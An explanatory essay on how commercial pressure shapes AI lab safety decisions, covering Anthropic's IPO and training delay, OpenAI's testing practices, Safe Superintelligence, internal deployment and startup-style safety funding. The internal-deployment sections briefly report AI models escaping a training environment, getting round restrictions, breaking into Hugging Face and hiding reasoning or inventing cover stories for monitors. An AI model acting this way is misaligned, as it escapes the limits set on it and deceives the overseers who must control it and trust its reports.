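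Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in a record IPO (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)). The IPO valuation was about 46 times the company's annualized first-half revenue. Investors will pay that only if they expect revenue to keep rising fast, and that growth probably requires a steady supply of better models.

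The listing also affects who can resist that pressure. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes. If they vote together, other shareholders cannot force them to hurry. But many employees also own shares, and *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) notes that they could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. An employee who argues for delaying a risky model may now be risking the value of the other 90%.

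Recruitment can also favour caution. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that many employees had joined for its safety mission, and could lose morale or leave if they came to think the company was not living up to it. This gives the company a commercial reason to be careful, but only if employees can tell when it is being careless.

Enforcing usage policies can also conflict with earning revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. For first-half revenue alone, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, more than the operating loss for the same period. The estimate does not show how serious the violations were, but it gives a sense of how much money strict enforcement could cost.

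### The case that safety is a cover

Jan Leike made the best-known version of this charge when he left OpenAI in May 2024, within days of the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote that products had come before safety culture, that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reports that current and former staff of the two companies published a letter that June warning that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid oversight.

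In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, whereas testers had spent months on GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the shorter testing time to better automation.

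Automation is a fair explanation for some of the change, since software can run tests in an hour that once took people weeks. It is less convincing for dangers that take human persistence or imagination to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing.

The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

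Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause proved competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had updated the framework at all, but objected that it had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

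The safety argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. However, two labs with such clauses could keep lowering their standards in response to each other. OpenAI's promise to keep the overall risk from rising would prevent this only if the company judged its own effect honestly.

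### Whether one release can serve both ends

Labs can argue that a profit motive is compatible with public benefit, just as a drug company profits from medicines that help its customers recover. The user data that improve a product can also improve safety testing. For example, OpenAI replays old conversations to predict a new model's faults. But user data can also harm safety, as when training on thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users.

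Another defence is that revenue pays for safety research, but this is true only of the revenue a lab spends on it. OpenAI's income was growing when the company reportedly failed to give Leike's team the computing power it had promised. Outsiders could check this defence more easily if labs published how much of their computing power goes to safety work each year.

Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible safety case for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told prospective investors that the company must manage AI's risks carefully while running a viable business. Both statements may be sincere, but a company that cared mainly about revenue would also have reason to make them.

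### Observable tests of motive

An observer can't tell from a safe and profitable release why the lab made it. A lab's choices are better evidence of its motives when caution costs it money. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to put safety or revenue first, and that when monitoring isn't ready, a safety-first lab would delay release 80% of the time and a revenue-first lab 20%. After seeing one delay, the observer should raise the probability that the lab puts safety first from 50% to 80% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2)). If the delay cost so little that a revenue-first lab would accept it 60% of the time, the probability would rise only to 57%.

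A lab that releases models mainly to learn about safety should behave in several ways that a purely commercial one would avoid:

- It delays a release when tests or monitoring are not ready, even if a rival is about to launch.
- It begins with no more users than it needs in order to learn what it wants to know.
- It acts on bad news that costs it money, such as by withdrawing a version that users like or dropping a paying customer.
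- It publishes what it learns, including its mistakes, although a commercial lab would want to keep useful lessons from its rivals.

Several known cases meet some of these tests and fail others.

| Case | Signs of a safety motive | Signs of a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI published larger versions in stages, along with what it had learned | Few, since it had no product to sell, though it gained publicity |
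| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI monitored use and called the release a research preview | It opened access to everyone in supported countries at once |
| Bard, 2023 | Google had held it back for years | Google released it within months of ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | OpenAI did run its safety tests | It reportedly compressed them to meet a launch date |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI withdrew it within days and published a critical review | It had released the update despite testers' doubts |
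| Long-running model, 2026 | OpenAI paused access until it had better monitoring, and described the failures | Few, but there were no paying customers to lose |

OpenAI was most careful with GPT-2 and the long-running model, when it had little to lose. It looks least careful at the GPT-4o launch, when it had announced a date and rivals were close behind. This pattern suggests that the company cares about safety but becomes less cautious under commercial pressure. The pattern is based on only a few public cases, though. Outsiders rarely hear about models that a lab quietly delayed or abandoned, so the record may understate the labs' caution.

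Eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The news could have led its new shareholders to sell, so the decision is better evidence of a safety motive than any statement in its prospectus. Still, outsiders do not know whether the company had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power, which limits the strength of this evidence.

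Labs could make their motives easier to judge by telling an independent body, before each release, which tests they intend to finish and when they hope to launch. The body could later publish the plan alongside what the lab did, so anyone could see whether the lab had delayed the launch to finish testing or skipped tests to launch on time.

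## Building AI without releasing it

A lab that sells nothing has no launch date to meet or paying customers to lose. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded a company on that idea in 2024. Anthropic had done something similar in 2022, when it did not release its first Claude model, but it later decided to sell its models. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had models much stronger than any they had released, and their staff disagreed about whether to release them at all.

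### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. He left in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In a post that Dataconomy reproduced, they called it "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab, with one goal and one product". A straight shot means building superintelligence without selling any other product first.

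The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", Fortune (2024) reported. They also intended their business model to insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure, according to AP's *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. But on its website, which SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted, the company also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It did not explain there how anyone could check that safety was ahead.

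SSI still needed money for computers. In 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 alone were more than twice that.

SSI has no quarterly sales targets, but it still faces commercial pressure. Its investors can wait longer than customers, but they expect a return. A company with about 50 employees and no revenue is worth $32 billion only if it eventually sells something extremely valuable. Some of SSI's backers were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

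On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from the chip maker Nvidia, which SSI expected to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that neither company disclosed the sum. Globes put it at about $5 billion and expected SSI to spend it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had invested after seeing some of SSI's secret research. The investment is some evidence that the research is promising, but Nvidia profits from SSI's growth, so it is not an independent judge of whether the research is safe.

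In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another SSI investor, then announced that he had access to an unnamed model and called it the most important release of the year. Commentators guessed that it was SSI's. No confirmed launch seems to have followed by early December 2026, two and a half years after the company began. SSI had also released no notable research papers by July, so outsiders have had almost nothing to judge its work by.

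According to the rumours, the model keeps learning after its training ends, changing its parameters as it reads. Some experts told Globes that this should make it safer. It would also make testing harder, because the model people used in March might differ from the one the company tested in January. The safety case would have to cover how the model changes as well as how it behaves at launch.

### Sutskever's reasons for releasing earlier

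In November 2025 Sutskever discussed the straight shot with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He still saw merit in staying out of the market, because competition forces labs into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change its plan, both because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he saw great value in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. He doubted that people could understand such systems by reading essays about them.

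The first practical reason is that investors will not wait indefinitely. Sutskever told Patel that progress since 2020 had come mostly from more data and computing power, and that AI was now returning to an age of research. That makes progress harder to plan, because a company cannot schedule new ideas the way it schedules chip purchases.

The second reason is close to OpenAI's argument that early releases give society time to adapt. Sutskever said he had come to value deploying AI incrementally and in advance more than he used to. Even after a straight shot, he expected SSI to release its product gradually. His disagreement with OpenAI is therefore mostly about how capable the first product should be.

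He also described the system he envisioned as something like a very able teenager who knows little about any particular job but learns quickly. It would go out into the economy and learn different kinds of work by trial and error. This fits poorly with the promise to emerge only when the product is ready, because the product would acquire many of its abilities in use. SSI could test how the system learns before release, but it could not test everything the system would later learn.

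### Why Anthropic sells its models

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up AI progress. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

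It's hard to tell how much the restraint achieved. It may have delayed a public race by several months, but one lab could not prevent the race once another was willing to release a comparable model. By holding back, Anthropic probably lost the chance to have the first popular chatbot.

The company builds frontier models mainly because some safety problems appear only in the most capable systems, and researchers need access to those systems to study the problems. Sales help pay for training the models, but a lab could also raise that money from investors without releasing anything, as SSI has.

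In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another reason, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its responsible practices help it recruit. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this.

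Amodei admits that this strategy involves "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and notes that the company has given up revenue and some of its lead to stick to its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the recruiting effect is real but argues that Anthropic is racing towards both safer practices and superintelligence, and drawing other labs into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence its rivals from second place.

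A commenter called RogerDearnaley defended Amodei with rough odds in the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

Whether it is depends on how Anthropic affects the other labs. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of success is:

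0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%

If Anthropic withdrew and nothing else changed, the chance would fall to 60%. But if its withdrawal slowed the race enough to raise the other labs' odds above 68%, the world would be safer without it. If Anthropic stayed and its example raised the other labs' odds from 60% to 65%, the chance would be 71%. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about the size of these two effects, and nobody has measured them.

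The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. If the leaders of five labs each believe their own lab is the safest, at least four of them are wrong, but all five have a reason to keep racing.

### Restricted access

Instead of releasing a model to everyone or keeping it private, a lab can give it to selected customers. The US government pushed labs towards this in the summer of 2026, when it intervened over GPT-5.6 and over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's two strongest models. OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" until the public release on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

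A release to trusted partners resembles the canary stage of a staged rollout, with the advantage that the partners have agreed to take part. But web companies usually want canary users who resemble the rest of their users. Partners trusted by a lab or government are unlikely to attack the model's safeguards, so their good experience is little evidence of what criminals would do with the model. Testers who act as attackers have to provide that evidence.

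In November 2026 Anthropic went further and voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The models it already sold stayed available, so the company kept its existing income while giving up some growth.

### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

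Amodei announced the pause in his essay of 30 November, along with two measures that affect models before anyone outside the company can use them. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the parameter files that would let a thief run the model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

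Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If 100 people spent six weeks on this work, they would do about as much as one person could do in 12 years. That is a substantial effort, but small compared with the years of research that some critics think the problem needs.

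Under the other measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei suggests that the law should eventually require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

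Some readers suspected the training delay was less of a sacrifice than it sounded. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computers for the next stage of their training. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. RogerDearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers as a sacrifice that would be harder to fake.

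Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei could not have been sure they would, but the rise makes the delay weaker evidence that the company will put safety first when that costs its shareholders money.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project measured the delay differently. It estimated how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, and published the results in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

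| Measure | Median estimate of what it delays |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, if kept throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | The same two milestones by about 2 months and by 3.5 to 5 months |

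The six-week delay sets Anthropic back only days because its other research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments to find better training methods, then use those methods when the run begins in January. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. If every model helps to build the next, the lab loses time at each step.

These estimates come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. He also thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the numbers. The estimates also leave out whatever Anthropic achieves with the time. A lab that used six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal would have gained more than two or three days' safety.

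Lifland welcomes the measures but thinks they fall far short. He expects that making the risks very small will take many years, and he thinks the American lead over China is too short for that without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

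They also disagree about how a government should control the pace. Amodei would let it block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to a safety engineer's approach, and it requires somebody to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, because he doubts that regulators can make such judgements reliably yet. A cap is easier to check, but it slows careful and careless research alike unless the rules exempt safety work.

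### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control was a reason both to build AI and to limit it. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

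Altman had argued for iterative deployment, in which labs learn how to make AI safe by releasing it, whereas the new proposal would require the evidence before a lab went further. The two approaches are compatible if each release supplies evidence for the next limit, but they conflict if a model can be dangerous before its release, because the lab then needs the evidence earlier.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words (or parts of words) in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is:

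perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the right next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At 50% the perplexity is 2, so a lower score is better. Labs can compute perplexity easily and use it to compare models on the same text. But a lab can make a model much better at hacking by rewarding it for successful attempts, without making it better at predicting text. One model could therefore be much more dangerous than another with the same score.

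OpenAI's proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI can get does not specify the first limit, who would check that labs complied, or any penalty (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The company says it has already shown restraint by pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

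OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs do not fall behind. This argument is reasonable and fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that two firms may both prefer restraint but neither will choose it alone. It also lets a lab support limits in public without slowing down before others agree. Anthropic's six-week delay is a smaller commitment, but it does not depend on anyone else.

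### What changes when a model stays inside the lab

In November 2026, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also considering whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, in which a lab uses its own model for real work before, or instead of, releasing it publicly.

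Each way of holding back leaves different risks:

| What the lab does | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delays training | Every risk from the new model, until training starts | Risks from existing models, and from rivals who continue |
| Trains a model but waits before using it for AI research | The speed at which AI improves itself | Theft, and harm during testing |
| Uses a model only internally | Misuse by the public and pressure from customers | Theft, misuse by insiders, and harm by the model itself |
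| Admits trusted partners | Most misuse by the public | The internal risks, plus mistakes by the partners |

Keeping a model private can greatly reduce misuse. If one person in a million would use a model to attempt mass murder, a service with a billion users would have about 1,000 such users. A lab with 5,000 employees would have about a one in 200 chance of employing one, assuming its staff are no more dangerous than anyone else. This advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights, since the thief could run the model without the lab's safeguards. The case for keeping models private therefore depends on the security that Amodei emphasizes.

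Keeping a model internal also removes the pressure to please customers. A lab would have no reason to train an internal model on thumbs-up ratings, which helped make GPT-4o flatter people. But the lab's own staff can still exert pressure. If a model makes every programmer in the company faster, withdrawing it becomes hard even without outside customers.

A private model gets less scrutiny than one with millions of users. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million tasks. If a lab's staff gave the model 100,000 tasks a day, they would encounter the fault about once every 100 days. A public service handling a billion tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times daily. Keeping the model private would mean the lab learned about the fault much more slowly, but far fewer people would suffer from it.

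That trade looks good if each failure is small, but an internal model can have more power than a public one. It may write the code that trains its successor, or work on the systems meant to monitor it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The long-running OpenAI model got round its restrictions during limited internal use. According to Mills, unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, and the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for human monitors.

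Outsiders may not hear of such failures. Journalists and researchers can test a public chatbot, but the staff debates reached the public because employees spoke to a reporter. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which could replace some of this scrutiny. Their scrutiny would be stronger if they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

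Laws that focus on products can also miss private models. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a lab that sells nothing would avoid them no matter how capable its model was. The EU's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and that the government be able to block either step. Lifland supports this, though he expects disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk.

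Finally, the public has less time to adapt. According to Mills, both companies' unreleased models are far more powerful than the ones they sell. People have glimpsed their abilities, for example when a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a mathematical proof doesn't show a school or hospital how the same model would change its work.

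The gap between a lab's private models and what the public knows grows if AI development speeds up. If models improve by one unit a month, a lab that keeps each model private for six months is six units ahead. If improvement accelerates to three units a month, the same delay puts it 18 units ahead. Rivals would also find it harder to tell how far ahead the lab was, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a long delay between development and release makes restraint harder to sustain.

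Mills describes a compromise in which the most capable systems stay inside the companies, while outsiders get products for science, business and other fields. This would let people benefit without giving them direct control of the strongest models. But it would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else could match or inspect closely. Altman said in October that it would be unacceptable for one lab to hold AI and share out the gains, and keeping frontier models private could be a step towards that.

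### Whether a straight shot avoids the first critical try

A lab can face the first critical try without releasing a model, because a system could become able to do irreparable damage while it is still on the lab's own computers. This might happen before the public knows the model exists.

Whether a straight shot makes the moment more abrupt depends on what the lab does in private. SSI could build steadily stronger models, test each one and turn back if the results were bad. For its researchers, this could be as gradual as OpenAI's path. It might be safer, because no customers would be waiting for the next version and no rival could copy the models by training on their answers.

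The change would be much more abrupt for everyone else. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that half of what people know about safety survives each unit of progress. If the public moved to superintelligence in five steps of one unit, half of the lessons from each step would apply to the next, but if it moved five units at once, only about 3% (0.5⁵) of its earlier lessons would still apply. SSI's researchers might have learned at every step, but banks, governments and others who had to live with the system would have learned almost nothing from using it.

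Carlsmith's hope of preventing one AI system from taking over depends on spreading power, so that others have AI strong enough to resist it. A lab that secretly got far ahead would undermine this, as would several labs that each kept their best models private without first giving defenders access.

SSI's plan is less risky in this respect because other companies do release their models. By the time SSI launches a product, the public will have had years of experience with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and its rivals may have systems of similar strength. If SSI's first product is only slightly better than theirs, its release will not be very abrupt. SSI would lose this protection if its competitors all kept their strongest models private.

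## Startup methods in AI safety organisations

Safe Superintelligence has founders and investors like other startups, but it does not seek early customers. Organisations that study or try to reduce the dangers of AI have also adopted parts of the startup model. Some spend money as venture capitalists do, while others set growth targets, sell services to labs or hire very quickly. These practices come from companies whose failures usually cost only money.

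### Hits-based giving and fast grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. In *Hits-Based Giving*, co-founder Karnofsky (2016) wrote that it would support projects more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. The organisation would rate a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, since both prevent 500 on average. Karnofsky compared this approach to venture capital and noted that his thinking overlapped with a 2012 essay by Paul Graham. At an Open Philanthropy (2017) research event, he described a funder who makes ten big bets, nine of which fail "miserably and even comically".

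One weakness of the comparison is that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can leave the world worse off. If the riskier grant also had a 1% chance of helping to cause an accident that killed 100,000 people, it would cause 1,000 deaths on average, twice as many as it prevents. Karnofsky advises funders to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, and to be more cautious if the damage could be large. This is similar to how a safety engineer lists hazards, but it is hard to apply. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether helping OpenAI made the world safer.

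Hits-based giving also relaxes some ordinary checks. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Some of the people whose advice he valued most were his friends, and he didn't want to exclude them. Staff had to disclose such connections to whoever approved the grant and look for the best arguments against it. But since August 2017 the organisation has not written publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the groups it funds, so outsiders can't easily judge how well these precautions work.

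Grantmakers also handle a lot of money per person. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that one Coefficient Giving team of 11 people gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million each.

Some funders let individuals make grants without a committee. Longterm Wiki's *Epistemic & Forecasting Organizations*, a reference page of uncertain reliability, describes one called Manifund, which gives chosen experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and can pay for a project in less than a week. Suppose 20 experts independently judge a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A committee of these experts voting by majority would rarely approve the project, but it would be slower and might reject a good idea that only one member understood. Delegated grants therefore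 suit projects that can't do much harm.

*Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, which announces the winners of a Manifund essay prize, predicts unprecedented funding from sales of Anthropic and OpenAI shares and from OpenAI's foundation. If that happens, safety organisations would depend partly on donors whose wealth came from the labs, and might become slower to criticise those labs.

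### Growth targets and accelerators

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and has steered many people towards AI safety. In June 2015 it joined Y Combinator, where Sam Altman advised it on strategy. Y Combinator treats non-profits almost exactly like companies, except that it gives them $100,000 instead of buying shares.

According to 80,000 Hours' *What's it like being a nonprofit in Y Combinator?* (2015), the organisation wanted more readers to make significant changes to their career plans, but these changes took too long to show up in weekly figures. It instead tried to increase the time people spent reading its site by at least 10% a week. Reading time rose from 50 to 170 hours a day in about two months. Whenever the team talked of doubling something, someone would ask, "how about 10x?"

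Will MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Why nonprofits should apply to Y Combinator* that the organisation's key measure grew twelvefold in the year after it took part in the programme. That is about 5% a week, whereas growth of 10% a week would have multiplied the measure by about 142 (1.1⁵²). He listed some of Y Combinator's rules of thumb, such as launching early and not thinking too hard about the long-term vision, and guessed that they are right about 70% of the time. He thought policy think-tanks and basic research groups probably wouldn't benefit from the programme. He also warned that a charity can easily maximise a number unrelated to people's wellbeing, such as textbooks delivered.

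*Take the growth approach to evaluating startup non-profits, not the marginal approach* (Todd, 2015) urged donors to judge young charities partly as Y Combinator judges startups. *Why donate to 80,000 Hours* equates this approach with hits-based giving. It estimates from a sample that more than 200 people in 2016 switched to one of the problems 80,000 Hours considered most important, which included AI safety. That count would include a reader who then joined an AI lab, whether they made its models safer or only more capable.

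Accelerators for AI safety have since appeared. Catalyze Impact helps people find co-founders and early funding for safety organisations, and Seldon Lab supports safety startups much as Y Combinator supports other companies. Other programmes train researchers instead of founders. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends two, MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. Accelerators can measure how much money their startups raise much more easily than whether the founders would stop a project that had become dangerous.

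The field has grown as quickly as a successful startup. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025, an increase of 3,000%. The field therefore doubled about every 1.6 years. At that rate, even if nobody left, about half its members would always have less than 1.6 years' experience. Fast hiring brings in new ideas, but it also means that few people in the field remember earlier mistakes.

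### Anthropic's shareholders and its trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Its directors can put safety ahead of revenue, but the law does little to make them, since normally only shareholders can sue if directors neglect the public purpose. Anthropic therefore created a separate body to watch over its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members with no financial stake in the company, who would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board.

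loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out how the seven board seats worked shortly before the company listed its shares:

| Who chooses the directors | Seats | Directors on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

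When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. But with one seat vacant, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, so a vacancy matters more on this board than on an ordinary one.

The trustees choose their own successors. In July they added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026), and in October the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also block company decisions, but calls it opaque. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, which loops assumes lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Outsiders can't check how large that majority must be.

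In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share listing to put more pressure on this arrangement. The founders' voting majority protects them from impatient shareholders, but it also stops shareholders from overruling founders who are themselves in a hurry, as OceanGate's Stockton Rush was. The trust is the main internal check on that danger, but there seems to be no public case of it overruling Anthropic's managers.

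Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards its mission and ends with comments from the trust. Regular reports like this would be more useful if the trustees also described any disagreements with management.

Anthropic has also tied its charitable giving to its growth. In October it committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, so the fund could hold 11% after three such rises. The public would share more of the gains if Anthropic succeeded, but people who hoped to benefit from the fund would also have a reason to want the company to grow quickly.

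### Safety companies and their customers

According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, investors put about $268 million into safety startups. Unlike grant-makers, they expect a return. Some of these startups test models for dangerous abilities. Others, such as Goodfire, work on interpretability and sell tools for examining what happens inside a model. The study counted only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, although the subject attracts much scientific attention, so investors may be filling a gap that charities left.

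A company that sells such tools learns quickly whether they are useful, because customers stop paying if they aren't. This feedback is less reassuring when the company tests models. If an evaluator earns equal fees from four labs and one leaves after a critical report, the evaluator loses a quarter of its income, while the lab can look for a more lenient replacement. Financial auditors are also tempted to go easy on clients, but they have many more possible customers and answer to regulators.

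METR, a non-profit evaluator, does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Labs therefore cannot pressure it by withholding payment, but a lab that disliked its findings could still stop cooperating. An evaluator would be more independent if the law required labs to give it access and a public body funded it.

Startups can also draw people away from safety work. In 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a group that measures and forecasts AI progress, announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate work. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash complained that this damaged trust, because people share information with a forecasting group assuming its staff won't use it to speed up AI. An Epoch employee replied that people will naturally use what they learn for purposes they think are good, and that casebash's view would lead to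 an intellectual bubble. Both have a point, since a group that hires only people who share its fears may make worse forecasts, but a more varied group can't control what its former staff do.

### A startup inside the British government

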